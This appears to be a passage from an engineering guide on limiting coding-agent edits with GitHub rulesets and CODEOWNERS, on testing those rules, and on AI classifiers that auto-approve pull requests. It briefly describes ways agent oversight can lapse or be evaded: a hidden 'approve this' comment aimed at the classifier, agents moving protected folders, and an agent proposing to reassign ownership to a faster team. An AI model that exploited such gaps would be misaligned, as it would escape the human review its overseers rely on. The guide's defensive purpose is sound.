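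The shop blocks agents from changing a file only if an edit could do harm before a reviewer sees it or could weaken the other rules. For most other files, an owner can review the edit in time, so blocking it would only discard work that might have been good.

Blocking agent edits to the shop's workflows would take engineers about as much time as reviewing them. If an owner spent twenty minutes reviewing each of the week's seven edits, that would take two hours and twenty minutes. If GitHub blocked all seven, and three were edits nobody had asked for, an engineer would have to write only the other four by hand, which would take two hours at half an hour each. These estimates are rough, but workflow edits are usually short, so writing one isn't much slower than checking one.

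For login code, by contrast, two approvals from the identity team give good protection, because a bad edit to `auth/session.py` harms customers only after the merge. The shop gets five changes a week to `auth/`, and their ten approvals take a little over three hours. If writing each change by hand took half a day, blocking agents there would take up two and a half days of an engineer's time every week.

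A team can sometimes make a block unnecessary. If Copilot's cloud agent is the only agent in use, GitHub by default doesn't run an edited workflow until a person approves the run. Owner approval is then enough for workflow files, as long as the default is still on and whoever approves the run checks those files first. Removing passwords from workflows that run on push has a similar effect for any agent, because there would be much less to steal through a bad edit.

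Blocking a path also blocks automation that the team relies on, such as Dependabot, which edits files under `.github/workflows/` to update the ready-made steps that workflows use. The shop can put Dependabot on the bypass list and require the infrastructure team's approval before its pull requests merge. That approval is then the only safeguard against a bad update, which is a reasonable risk for a tool that makes one predictable kind of edit but not for a coding agent.

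## Testing the rules and keeping ownership current

One wrong character in a path, or a forgotten entry on a bypass list, can disable any of the shop's rules without an error, and the settings page will still show the ruleset as active. Before relying on a rule, the team should use the agent's own account to submit a change that the rule is meant to block, and confirm that it is blocked. The team should repeat the test from time to time, because a rule can stop working when somebody leaves the company or moves a folder.

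### Running a ruleset in trial mode

When a GitHub ruleset has the status "Evaluate", GitHub doesn't enforce its rules but records which actions would have broken them. GitHub announced this feature for Enterprise Cloud customers, so a company on a cheaper plan may have only the "Active" and "Disabled" statuses.

The hotel booking site could test its ruleset for login code and SQL this way by setting `"enforcement": "evaluate"` in the JSON file before importing it. Its general ruleset should stay active, because switching an existing ruleset to "Evaluate" would remove its protection during the trial.

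The results are in the repository's settings, under "Rules" and then "Insights". Each log entry is a pass, a failure or a bypass, and failures from a trial have an "evaluate" label. An administrator can filter the log by ruleset, branch, account and time period, and expand an entry to see which rule failed.

The easiest log entries to check are those for merges the team remembers. Suppose a developer merged an agent's edit to `src/auth/login.py` with one approval from the security team. The log should show a failure, because the new rule requires two. A pass probably means the pattern doesn't match the file. If there is no entry, the ruleset may not cover the branch. A failure on a page template means some pattern is too broad.

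Kaschimer (2026), in *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets*, suggests a trial of one to two weeks. That is long enough for a folder that changes every day, but a folder that changes twice a month may not appear in the log. The shop can also test its required check for agents this way, because a status check in an "Evaluate" ruleset runs but doesn't have to pass (GitHub, *Troubleshooting rules*).

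A team without trial mode can create a branch called `rules-test`, point an active copy of the ruleset at it, and open test pull requests against that branch. A push ruleset has no branch setting, so the team has to test it in a spare private repository with the same folder names.

The log is still useful after the ruleset is active. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) released a dashboard that charts passes, failures and bypasses over time and shows which accounts bypass the rules most. For a whole organisation, it also shows which repositories have the most bypasses. A bypass by an agent's account always needs an explanation. Repeated failures by an agent on the same path suggest that its instructions don't mention the rule. Accounts with the "Exempt" setting may not appear in the bypass data, because GitHub silently skips the rules for them.

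### Listing errors in the CODEOWNERS file

GitHub highlights errors when someone opens the CODEOWNERS file in a browser, and its API returns a list of them:

```
gh api "repos/shop/store/codeowners/errors?ref=main"
```

The list of errors should be empty. In Debian's copy of *repos_codeowners.go*, part of a library for calling GitHub's API, each error includes the line and column, the kind of error, the faulty text, a message and sometimes a suggested correction. The `ref` value selects the branch, so CI can check an edited CODEOWNERS file before it merges.

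The library describes the errors the API reports as syntax errors. A line that gives `/auth/` to a team that doesn't exist may still have valid syntax, so the shop should put a misspelt team name in the CODEOWNERS file on a test branch and see whether the API reports it. If it doesn't, a script will have to look up each owner separately.

An empty list also doesn't show that the right people own the code. A CODEOWNERS file can be valid even if its lines are in the wrong order or it uses a pattern like `auth/*`, which misses subfolders. Hovering over the shield icon in a file's header on GitHub shows the file's owner and the number of the CODEOWNERS line that assigned that owner. Checking one file in each protected folder, and one in a subfolder, takes a few minutes.

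### One test pull request for each protected path

The final test is a pull request with a harmless edit, such as a changed comment, opened from the account the agent normally uses. An administrator's account could give a different result because it may be on a bypass list. The pull request must not be a draft, since GitHub doesn't ask owners to review drafts.

| Step | Expected result | What another result may mean |
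|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes a changed comment in `.github/workflows/test.yml` | GitHub rejects the push | the restriction is off, its pattern is wrong, or the agent's account can bypass it |
| The agent opens a pull request that changes a comment in `auth/session.py` | GitHub asks the identity team for a review | the file has no valid owner |
| A web developer approves | the pull request still can't merge | owner approval isn't required, or the file has no owner |
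| One identity engineer approves | it still can't merge, because `auth/` needs two approvals | the required reviewer rule doesn't match the path |
| A second identity engineer approves | it can merge | another rule or a failing check is in the way |
| The agent pushes another changed comment | GitHub dismisses the approvals | the dismissal setting is off |

Between the fourth and fifth steps, the tester can also tell the agent to merge the pull request itself. GitHub should refuse. If the merge succeeds, the agent's account can bypass the rule, and the only damage is a stray comment in `main`.

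Each path needs its own test because one working rule can hide a broken one. If the agent pushes edits to `test.yml`, CODEOWNERS and `AGENTS.md` together, GitHub will reject the push even if only one of the three patterns is correct. The shop needs three separate pushes for its restricted files and six pull requests for the paths that need approval. A seventh pull request, which changes only a page template, should not be sent to any expert for review, and if it is, a pattern covers too many files.

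The team can close these pull requests without merging them. It should rerun the tests after any ruleset change and when it starts using another company's agent, which may use a different account.

### What can merge when an owner is missing

The most important failure to understand is a protected path without a valid owner. GitHub's documentation partly covers what happens in this case. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, so an earlier line may decide the owner. It assigns no owner when a line names a user or team that doesn't exist or lacks access. Anyone with write access can approve changes to a path that has no owner.

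Together, these rules suggest that an agent's edit to login code could merge with any colleague's approval if the identity team no longer existed, though the sources don't fully agree. SSW, a software consultancy, writes that GitHub silently ignores an owner without write access. But Plushcap's *GitHub CODEOWNERS*, which summarizes the security company Arnica's tests of several faulty files, reports that with an empty CODEOWNERS file, anyone with write access except the author could approve a merge, even though owner approval was required. In the same tests, a misconfigured team could block the merge even when the approver had write access.

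| Fault in the `/auth/` line | Approval a change to login code then needs |
|---|---|
| no line matches, or the matching line has no owner | any writer's |
| invalid syntax, and an earlier line matches | the earlier line's owner |
| invalid syntax, and no other line matches | any writer's |
| one of two owners is invalid | presumably the other owner's |
| the only owner is missing or lacks access | any writer's according to the documentation, but the merge may be blocked |

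For the last case, a team should assume that GitHub will allow the merge unless a test shows that it blocks it. To test this, the team can put a made-up team name in the CODEOWNERS file on `rules-test`, have a colleague approve a pull request there, and see whether GitHub allows the merge.

A change to an unowned file needs "any writer's approval" only if the branch requires at least one approval. If the required number is zero and the team relies on owner approval alone, the change can merge with no approval. Where an administrator has let Copilot's approvals count, the one approval might come from Copilot instead of a person. A required reviewer rule doesn't have these gaps, because it doesn't depend on the CODEOWNERS file.

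According to the documentation for an earlier release of GitHub's self-hosted server, one line with invalid syntax stopped GitHub from using the whole CODEOWNERS file. A typing mistake in the line for a marketing folder could leave the login code without owners. Even on github.com, a bad line sometimes had this effect until about February 2022, when GitHub began to display the errors. A company with its own server should check the documentation for its version.

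If a named owner isn't a direct member of the project, GitLab may mark the approval rule as invalid and approve it automatically so that the merge request can proceed, according to GitLab's *Troubleshooting Code Owners*. The notice on the merge request is then the only sign that no owner reviewed the change.

### How ownership goes out of date

A CODEOWNERS file can pass every test and be wrong a month later, though nobody has edited it.

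If the CODEOWNERS line for `/payments/` names only one engineer, the folder has no valid owner once that engineer leaves and the company removes them from its GitHub organisation. If the line names two engineers, the remaining one can still approve changes, so nobody notices the problem until that engineer leaves too. Naming a team avoids this, but a team can also lose members. If a rule needs two approvals from a team with only one member left, no change covered by that rule can merge.

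If an administrator renames the identity team to "accounts" in GitHub's settings, the CODEOWNERS file will still say `@shop/identity`. GitLab has the same problem, according to its documentation. The required reviewer rule should still work after the change, because it stores the team's ID number. The old name also becomes available for reuse. If the company later creates another team called "identity" and gives it write access, that team will own the login code even though nobody decided it should.

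If an agent moves `auth/` to `services/identity/` while tidying up, the `/auth/` line no longer matches anything, and the agent's next edit to the session code doesn't need the identity team's approval. The move also breaks the required reviewer rule and any push restriction on the old path, since both use file patterns. A default owner makes the problem harder to spot. On the hotel site, a moved login folder would go to the developers under the `*` line, so every file would still have an owner, but the security team would no longer be asked to review changes to it.

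A developer asks an agent to add single sign-on, and the agent puts the code in a new `sso/` folder that no line in the CODEOWNERS file covers. The first pull request may get a careful review because it adds a visible feature, but later edits to `sso/` need only an ordinary approval.

### How common stale ownership is

The best long-running record is from Chromium. In a 2018 thread, *When people leave the project, please remove them from OWNERS*, a developer complained that old entries wasted reviewers' time and sent security bugs to people who no longer handled them. Hara (2021), in *[Action required] Removing inactive OWNERS*, counted 6,958 names in 4,056 OWNERS files and classed 462 of them, or 7%, as inactive. Those 462 had neither written nor reviewed a change in a directory they owned for six months, although the directory had received at least twenty changes in that time.

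That clean-up removed about 500 names. A year later, Hara (2022), in *Inactive OWNERS cleanup*, found 320 owners with no commits or reviews anywhere in Chromium for twelve months. One clean-up hadn't solved the problem, although some of the 320 may have looked after directories that hardly changed.

The second clean-up also showed that inactivity is an unreliable test of whether someone is still an owner. Hara first proposed removing 85 people without asking them. One engineer checked the first ten entries and found several mistakes, including people on long-term leave and active owners responsible for only a few files. After two weeks of argument, the project agreed that a tool would propose each removal and an existing owner would have to approve it.

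Facebook had the same problem on a larger scale. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Ownesty, a system that used machine learning to suggest owners for source files, database tables and other assets. The paper reports about 10,000 ownership changes in four months among roughly 100,000 scheduled data pipelines. Some of those changes came from a deliberate effort to correct the records, so the normal rate is lower.

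The Chromium and Facebook figures are from before coding agents were common. GitHub's clean-up of its own repositories is more recent. In early 2025 it had more than 11,000 active repositories, most with no clear owner, and only about 1,500 were attached to a service with a known team. GitHub opened a warning issue in each repository without an owner and archived it if nobody responded within 30 days. About 3,000 active repositories remained. These figures cover ownership of whole repositories, so they don't show how many CODEOWNERS lines were wrong.

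A stale entry is probably more dangerous on GitHub than in Chromium. In Chromium, a directory's owners normally also own its subfolders, so an inactive owner mostly slows review. On GitHub, an inactive owner can mean that nobody with the right knowledge has to review the change.

### Catching the problem in CI

GitHub (2021) describes a check in its main codebase that rejects new or edited files without ownership information. *How we organize and get things done with SERVICEOWNERS* (GitHub, 2023) explains how the company added a layer between files and teams. One file maps paths to services, such as `apps`, another maps each service to a team, and a script generates the CODEOWNERS file from them. If a different team takes over a service, an engineer changes one line, however many paths the service covers. The file that maps services to teams needs as much protection as CODEOWNERS, because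 an agent that edits one line there changes the owner of every path in that service.

GitHub's CI also requires every pattern to match at least one existing file. The shop could use a short script for this:

```bash
grep -Ev '^[[:space:]]*(#|$)' .github/CODEOWNERS |
while read -r pattern owners; do
  if [ -z "$(git ls-files --cached --ignored --exclude="$pattern")" ]; then
    echo "Matches nothing: $pattern"
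  fi
done
```

The script uses Git to list the repository's files that match each pattern. It should run on Linux, because Git on a Mac may treat `/Auth/` and `auth/` as the same folder. It doesn't handle patterns that contain spaces. Git also matches patterns such as `auth/*` slightly more broadly than GitHub does, so the script may miss a few lines that match no files on GitHub.

This check conflicts with the advice to merge an ownership line before an agent adds the code, because a line for `refunds/` matches nothing until the folder exists. Adding a short `README.md` to the folder in the pull request that introduces the line resolves the conflict.

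CI can require every new file to match a line in CODEOWNERS without requiring an owner, since the shop decided that most files don't need one. A line such as `/web/` with no owner after it records that the team considered the folder and left it open. This check would have failed when the agent created `sso/`, because no line matched it.

### A maintenance routine

CI can't detect that someone has left or stopped reviewing, so a person needs to check three measures regularly. The intervals here are only suggestions.

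| Measure | How often | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of files without a valid owner, not counting those left open on purpose | monthly | repair protected paths first |
| Lines that match nothing | on every pull request | find out whether the folder moved before deleting the line |
| Owners inactive for 90 days on paths that changed | every three months | ask the owner or team |

The 90-day period comes from Chromium's *Code Reviews*, which expects owners to have written or reviewed substantial work in their directory within that time. It makes an exception for directories that seldom change. The shop should do the same, because if nobody has changed `migrations/` in 90 days, its owners have had nothing to review.

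An owner's inactivity can also reveal a broken rule. If the organization requires owner approval, but twelve changes to `infra/` merged last quarter without any involvement from the directory's only owner, those changes got past the requirement somehow. The rule insights log should show whether somebody bypassed it.

GitHub's *Keeping repository maintainer information accurate* introduces cleanowners, a tool that can run every week and open a pull request to remove people who have left the organisation from CODEOWNERS. It doesn't check syntax or choose replacements, so whoever reviews the pull request should check that each edited line still has an owner.

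A script that removes code owners also needs a limit on how many removals it can propose in one run. Otherwise, a single faulty response from the staff directory could lead it to propose removing everyone. GitHub set a similar limit for its repository clean-up after staff realised that faulty data from their service catalogue could make many valid owners look invalid. If a run is about to archive too many repositories, it stops and alerts a person.

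### An audit of 1,000 files

Suppose a repository has 1,000 files, 260 of them in protected paths, and a CODEOWNERS file with 40 lines and no default owner. An engineer works out which line determines each file's owner.

| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| valid owner, with no sign of a problem | 640 |
| line without an owner, on purpose | 90 |
| no matching line | 150 |
| the only owner has left or lacks access | 70 |
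| valid owner, but inactive for 90 days | 50 |

The third and fourth rows add up to 220 files without a valid owner, or 22%. Only 30 of those are in protected paths. They are 18 login files that an agent moved to `services/identity/` and 12 payment files whose owner has left. The engineer can assign valid owners to all 30 by editing two lines, so those edits should go in a separate pull request that day.

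Another 58 files depend on two more lines whose owners have gone, and the company assigns new teams to those lines. The remaining 132 files are in eleven folders that agents have created since the last audit. After asking around, the engineer adds lines with owners for four of these folders (52 files) and lines without an owner for the other seven (80 files).

Five of the 40 lines match no files. One is the old `/auth/` line, which the engineer has already corrected, and the other four refer to folders that no longer exist. Deleting those four brings the number of lines changed in the audit to nineteen. Every file now either has a valid owner or is open on purpose.

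The 50 files with an inactive owner all belong to one team, and four agent pull requests have been waiting more than a month for its approval. The team may have moved to other work or may not know about the requests, so someone needs to ask. Removing the team as owner would let the pull requests merge, but protected code would then change without the team's review.

### Letting an agent propose new owners

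Finding the right owner for each of the eleven new folders is tedious, and an agent can do much of the searching. It could look up who wrote and reviewed changes to the files, which tickets led to those changes, and who works on which team now.

The closest test of this idea used cloud resources, such as databases and load balancers, rather than folders of code. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that looks for owners in tickets, code history, audit logs and staff directories. They compared it with Claude Code, which had access to the live systems but no preparation, on 100 resources in one organisation. They measured recall (how many of the known owners a system found) and precision (how well the records supported its proposals), giving more weight to people who build or run a resource. Their system reached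 92.1% recall and 86.6% precision, compared with 54.8% and 77.4% for Claude Code.

Both systems did well on resources with an owner's name attached. On resources without one, the prepared system found 117 of 123 people who worked directly on the resource, while Claude Code found 47. New folders without a CODEOWNERS line are more like this second group, so an agent given only a repository and a short instruction may miss many suitable owners. The authors work for a security vendor. They counted only owners that at least one of the two systems had found, so the true recall may be lower.

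Twelve of the prepared system's proposals failed the checks, eight of them because the proposed owner had left the company or wasn't in its directories. A short script can catch that mistake. It should confirm that each proposed owner exists and has write access, and that each proposed team has enough members to give the required approvals.

Commit history is also becoming weaker evidence of who understands the code. If an agent wrote most of `sso/`, the history names a bot or a developer who typed the request and may have read little of the result. Gilat and colleagues' system traces automated work to the people on the related ticket or commit. For code, the people who reviewed the changes and asked questions about them are probably better candidates for ownership than the author listed on the commit.

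The agent should give its reasons with each proposal, such as "reviewed nine of the last twelve changes". Ahlgren and colleagues designed Ownesty to explain its suggestions because people had to accept or reject them. They also point out that choosing an owner is partly a social decision. A team may know the code well but have no time to maintain it.

At least one approval for the new line must therefore come from an owner named in either the old line or the new one. The old owner knows why the path needed protection and can object if the change would weaken it. The new owner has to agree to do the reviews. Other people are poorly placed to judge either matter. Suppose an agent's change to `auth/` has waited three days for the identity team, and the agent proposes giving the folder to the web team, which usually answers within an hour. A busy colleague from a third team might approve that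 as a sensible update.

If the old owner is still at the company, their approval matters most, but the new owner should also agree. If the old owner has left, the new owner and whoever owns the CODEOWNERS file both have to approve.

GitHub doesn't enforce this, because only the infrastructure team owns the shop's CODEOWNERS file. Agents can't push edits to that file, so an agent must propose changes in an issue. An infrastructure engineer can mention both teams there, wait for the right one to agree, and then make the edit.

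## Finding out whether owners review, and sparing them low-risk changes

A working rule stops an agent's edit to `auth/session.py` from merging until the identity team approves it, but it can't ensure that anyone on the team reads the edit. An engineer with nine other requests waiting can click "Approve" in a few seconds, and GitHub records the same approval as it would after an hour's review.

There is little public evidence on what owners do. One large study measures how often they take part in open-source projects, and a few companies have published figures about their own reviews.

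### How open-source projects use the file

Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, searched the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Only 675 (6.75%) had a CODEOWNERS file, and 30 of those files contained errors. Projects with the file had a median of 204 contributors, versus 135 in a comparison group without one, and nearly four times as many pull requests.

The median file among the 645 valid ones has two rules, and 40% have only one. The pattern `*`, which matches everything, appears in 410 files and is the only rule in 244. The next most common patterns are `/.github/` in 48 files and `/docs/` in 36. Only 16 files have a line for the CODEOWNERS file itself, though a broader pattern often covers it.

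Most projects have rules that cover either nearly all of their files or very few. The rules cover at least 90% of the files in 430 projects, at most 10% in 127, and a share in between in only 88. Lulla and colleagues conclude that projects mainly use the file to protect things like build settings, workflows and documentation. That fits the 127 projects with narrow coverage better than the 430 with broad coverage, whose owners are also responsible for the application code. A single `*` line seems intended more to send every change to the maintainers than to identify dangerous files. The shop's approach of assigning owners to a few risky folders is less common.

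### How often owners take part

The researchers collected 844,492 pull requests from a random sample of 222 active projects. A named owner reviewed, approved or merged about 19% of them.

That percentage understates how active owners are, partly because it includes pull requests that changed no owned file. These made up 89% of pull requests in projects with narrow coverage. Among pull requests that changed an owned file, an owner reviewed 24% in the narrow projects and 26% in the broad ones. The researchers also sampled one recent merged pull request that changed an owned file from each of 162 projects. An owner had taken part in 65 of them, or 40%. The pooled figures are probably lower because a few very busy projects supply many of the pull requests.

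All of these figures still understate participation, because GitHub hides the membership of private teams. About two thirds of the relevant pull requests changed only team-owned files, and the researchers had to record those as having no owner involved, even if team members had approved them. Owners also write about one in six changes to owned files, and they can't approve their own changes. The median project names one individual owner, so there may be no other named owner to approve them.

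Counting only pull requests that changed files with an individual owner avoids most of the problem with teams. There were at least ten such pull requests in each of 120 projects. An owner approved 41% of them in the median project, and at least 90% in 15 projects.

Even the 41% doesn't measure how often people break a rule, because a project at 41% may never have required owner approval, and GitHub doesn't publish the history of that setting. The 15 projects above 90% are the most likely to have a requirement, but some may just have diligent owners. A team that does require approval should find an owner's approval on every merged change to an owned file, apart from the bypasses it knows about, so a figure of 41% would mean its rule isn't working.

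### Who the owners are

Of the 10,287 individual owners in the study, 79% weren't among their project's 100 most frequent committers, and only 1% were their project's most frequent committer. Lulla and colleagues suggest that projects often choose reviewers, maintainers or representatives of an organisation instead of the people who write most of the code.

Part of that 79% is due to the length of some owner lists. The median project names one person, so a small number of projects must name hundreds. A project with 1,000 owners must have at least 900 outside its top 100. Some of the other owners may be stale entries. The paper lists the activity of ten owners from outside the top 100 from 2022 to 2024, and three of them had no commits, pull requests or reviews.

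An owner doesn't need to be a heavy contributor. A security engineer who writes little of the login code can still be the right person to approve changes to it, as long as the engineer reads them.

### What happens to the workload

The study also compares the year before each project added a CODEOWNERS file with the year after. In the 139 projects that named individuals, pull requests rose by 27% and the owners' review activity rose by 61%, or about 26% per pull request. Owners also approved or merged 36% more often per pull request.

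The total amount of human review stayed about level, at 2% more per pull request. Somebody else therefore did less:

| Who reviewed | Share of human review before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| named owners | 20% | 25% |
| people who wrote at least 5% of a file's lines | 45% | 32% |
| everyone else | 35% | 43% |

The clearest change is that the people who wrote the code did less of the reviewing. The paper describes this as work moving towards the named owners. They did take on more of it, but the "everyone else" group gained more. That group includes authors the researchers couldn't match to a GitHub account and perhaps members of owning teams.

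The study had no control group of projects without a CODEOWNERS file, and projects that add one may be reorganising their reviews in other ways at the same time. Still, naming owners will probably give them more to review, but may not increase the total amount of review. About 65% of projects showed no statistically significant change in merge time, so the file didn't generally slow merging.

The data end on 9 October 2024, before coding agents opened many pull requests. In the year after each project added its file, accounts marked as bots opened 2.4% of the pull requests, and an agent that used a developer's account would have been counted as a person. The study therefore can't show whether owners answer agent pull requests as often as human ones, or whether they read less carefully when the number of requests doubles. It also covers only popular public projects, so its findings may not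 apply well to reviews at a private company.

### Approvals without scrutiny

Vercel, which hosts websites, measured signs of how much attention its reviewers paid. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. It receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and until 2026 a human had to approve every one. Reviewers approved over half of them without commenting, and 18% in under five minutes. The average pull request still took 29 hours to merge.

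Silent approvals don't prove Vercel's conclusion that mandatory review was "already theater". An engineer who reads a three-line colour change and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write. Silence on a 600-line change to the session code, or approval two minutes after the request, is more worrying, but the published figures don't separate approvals by the size or path of the change.

Reviewers are likely to scrutinize changes less as agents write more of them. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* says that people approve changes they don't fully understand when a thorough review takes more effort than it seems to be worth, and it attributes this to the workflow rather than to laziness. Buenahora (2026), in *A practical guide to risk-based code review*, cites a study of reviewers who saw more and more AI-written pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, they left 22% fewer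 inline comments, and pull requests waited more than three times as long. This is a secondhand account from a software vendor, and better code could also explain the increase in approvals and the drop in comments. However, the longer waits suggest that the reviewers were overloaded.

### How Vercel let low-risk changes merge

Vercel stopped requiring human review for changes that a risk classifier labels low risk. The classifier is a prompt to Google's Gemini model, which reads each pull request's title, description and diff. The model must quote lines from the diff and explain its reasoning before it chooses a label. Changes to login, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure are high risk and need a human's approval. Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are switched off are low risk, and an agent approves them.

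A pull request always goes to a human, regardless of the model's decision, if it changes a CODEOWNERS-protected path or has 100 or more changed files.

The path rule matters because the classifier makes mistakes. It labelled 8% of security changes and 7% of data integrity changes as low risk. A few of those may have been harmless, but the shop still couldn't leave its login code to the classifier alone. If that code is in an owned folder, a human sees changes to it even when the classifier labels them low risk.

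The company introduced the system in three phases. At first the classifier only recorded its labels, and engineers spent about three weeks correcting the prompt. Then it posted the labels on pull requests, with a link for reporting errors. Its approvals counted only in the last phase. The company had decided in advance to stop if people reverted more than 5.1% of changes (three times the usual 1.7%), if deployment rollbacks tripled, or if the engineers came to oppose the system.

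The system also needed protection against instructions hidden in the text it reads, such as "approve this" in a code comment. The classifier can't run code or call other tools, so the worst it can do is give a wrong label. First-time contributors never get automatic approval. If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, a human reviews the change.

During the experiment, 671 low-risk pull requests merged without review, and engineers reverted none of them. They reverted two of the 513 that people reviewed. Average merge time fell from 29 to 10.9 hours, and an agent now reviews and merges 58% of the repository's pull requests.

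### What the comparison supports

Engineers at Vercel could still ask for a review of any low-risk change, and they did for 43% of them, or 513 changes. Vercel calls these changes a control group and writes that skipping review made no measurable difference. But nobody assigned changes to the two groups at random, and an engineer who feels unsure about a change is more likely to ask for a review. The reviewed changes may therefore have been riskier from the start. If they were, review may have prevented problems that the comparison can't show.

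There are also too few reverts to compare the two groups. If review made no difference and the two reverts fell on any of the 1,184 changes by chance, both would land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The company calculated an upper limit of 0.6% for the revert rate of unreviewed changes, and the same method gives a range of about 0.1% to 1.4% for reviewed ones. These ranges overlap so much that review could have helped or done nothing.

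Reverts are a crude measure because they miss some mistakes. An engineer who finds a small mistake a week later will often fix it with a new change, and a permission check that lets the wrong person in may go unnoticed for months. The company also sells the kind of AI tools it tested, and nobody outside it has published a check of the data.

Engineers reverted about 0.17% of all the low-risk changes, a tenth of the repository's usual rate, so the classifier seems good at picking changes that seldom go wrong. That may be enough to justify skipping owner review for a page template. The experiment doesn't show that protected paths can skip it too, because changes to those paths always went to a person.

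However, the only rollback that involved an incident followed a change to the site's redirects. The classifier had labelled the change high risk, and a human had reviewed, approved and merged it. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that sending the right change to a person doesn't always prevent an incident.

It is also unclear whether people reviewed risky changes more carefully once they had fewer changes to read. Reviewers' weekly load fell from 13 pull requests to just over five, and they reached large high-risk changes in 9 hours instead of 24.7. But the share of high-risk changes they rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, but the 27.2% figure comes from "stage 2", apparently the phase in which the labels were visible but every change still needed a human reviewer.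 If so, the warning label explains the increase better than the lighter load does.

### Owned paths in other automatic approval systems

Other companies approve low-risk changes automatically too, but few of them use the CODEOWNERS file as a firm limit.

Cursor, which makes a code editor and coding agents, offers a service that can assign reviewers and approve pull requests. Help Net Security's *Cursor Automations turns code review and ops into background tasks* (2026) describes an early version called "agentic codeowners", though the agent isn't a code owner in GitHub's sense. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, the service reads the CODEOWNERS file from the base branch to choose reviewers. It doesn't look up the members of a team, so if a line names only `@shop/identity`, it may request a review from a recent committer or from nobody. GitHub still sends its own review request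 to the team.

The prompt in Cursor's *Assign PR reviewers* template, which teams can adapt, includes an instruction not to approve a change that needs a code owner's review. This is only an instruction to the model, so a team should rely on GitHub's owner approval requirement instead.

The template's examples also need checking against a team's own list. The template treats database migrations that only add simple columns or tables as very low risk. It gives test-only changes the same rating, which would include an agent deleting an acceptance test. The shop's owners for `tests/acceptance/` and `migrations/` would still have to approve such changes, but a team without those CODEOWNERS lines would get no human review. The template generally treats files that instruct AI models as risky, but *Cursor's Automated PR approval system at Framer*, an account of a company that adapted the template,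 lists new agent skills among the small changes the company wants to merge faster.

Framer also found that the agent sometimes approved a change, withdrew the approval and approved it again. Making the agent write down its evidence fixed that. A path rule never has this problem because it always gives the same result for the same file.

Teams can use a file called `APPROVAL_POLICY.md` to give Cursor's service stricter rules for a folder. If a pull request edits this file, Cursor uses the version on the base branch, as GitHub does with CODEOWNERS, so the policy file needs an owner for the same reason CODEOWNERS does.

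Ona, which makes a platform for coding agents, excludes sensitive changes from automatic approval by type, not by owner. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) lists six conditions for approval. A change must have fewer than 1,000 lines and must not touch database migrations, infrastructure or CI settings, login and permission logic, audit logs, or protobuf files, which define how services exchange data. The conditions don't cover payment code, so the shop couldn't copy them unchanged. The agent may still send a worrying payment change to a person, but no fixed condition requires it to.

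A person always clicks the merge button at Ona, which makes someone accountable. But Stark describes engineers merging while the work is still fresh, which suggests that they merge their own changes, and in that case the click isn't a second review. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the number of merged pull requests tripled. The account doesn't include figures for reverts or incidents, which would be more important than these results when three times as many changes go out.

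*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes the system closest to a path rule. At Rewind, a backup company, AI reviewers look for problems, but ordinary code makes the decision. It reads a policy file that lists paths where a human must always approve changes, such as login, secrets and encryption. The file itself has a code owner. An AI system proposed a list for each repository, and people checked every proposal, removing what didn't fit and adding what was missing. This is a practical way to start for a company with hundreds of repositories.

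In the first two weeks at Rewind, human reviewers agreed with about 99% of the AI's approvals, but people rarely object to small changes anyway. At Vercel, reviewers asked for changes on only 0.9% of low-risk pull requests, so a system that approved all of them would have agreed with the humans about as often.

GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* describes a plan to give each merge request a risk level from low to critical, with a minimum level for certain subjects. A change to login code, for example, will be rated at least high even if the model scores it low. Projects will be able to add their own minimums with path patterns and keywords, in the style of a CODEOWNERS file. GitLab leaves using the level to block or approve changes to a later project. The assessment runs only once, so a later commit can make it out of date, and GitLab would have to change that before an approval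 could safely depend on the level. Another proposal, GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review*, would let its AI reviewer approve changes, with a setting for whether that approval counts.

| System | What happens to a change on an owned path | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | a human must approve | a fixed rule outside the model |
| Cursor's template | the agent shouldn't approve if owner review is required | the prompt, and GitHub's setting if it is on |
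| Ona (Stark) | no rule about owners, but six conditions on size and type | an automated check of each change |
| Rewind (North) | a human must approve on listed paths | ordinary code and a policy file |
| GitLab's plan | some subjects and paths get a minimum risk level | nothing yet, as the level is only information |

Companies also disagree about what is low risk. Ona sends every CI change to a person. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* counts simple fixes to CI jobs and configuration changes as low risk, and requires only an AI review for them. The shop's agent would have described its edit to `test.yml` as a simple fix to a CI job, which needs only an AI review under Camunda's rule.

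Published safety figures from other companies add little. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of its pull requests merge on an AI's approval, and that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. The revert rates compare changes by who wrote them, not who reviewed them, and the agents may have had easier tasks. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports no incidents after 500 AI approvals but has no comparison group. Neither account describes a rule for owned paths.

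### Adding a classifier to the shop's rules

The shop could combine the two methods with settings it already has. GitHub requires one approval for every change to `main`, plus approval from the owners of any owned file. A classifier's account approves low-risk changes and submits no review on the rest. A correction to a page template can then merge on the classifier's approval, while a change to `auth/` still needs approval from two identity engineers.

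This works only if most files have no owner. On the hotel site, the line `* @hotel/dev` gives every file an owner, so even if the classifier approved a spelling correction, the merge would still wait for a developer. The same would happen in the many open-source projects that have a `*` line and require owner approval. The hotel site would first have to remove owners from its low-risk folders.

Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* instead advises teams to give every path an owner and make sure that the owners are people, because a bot's approval can count towards the required number of approvals. This suits a company that wants a person to approve every change, but it rules out automatic approval. A company that wants human review for some changes and automatic approval for others has to decide which folders don't need a person's approval.

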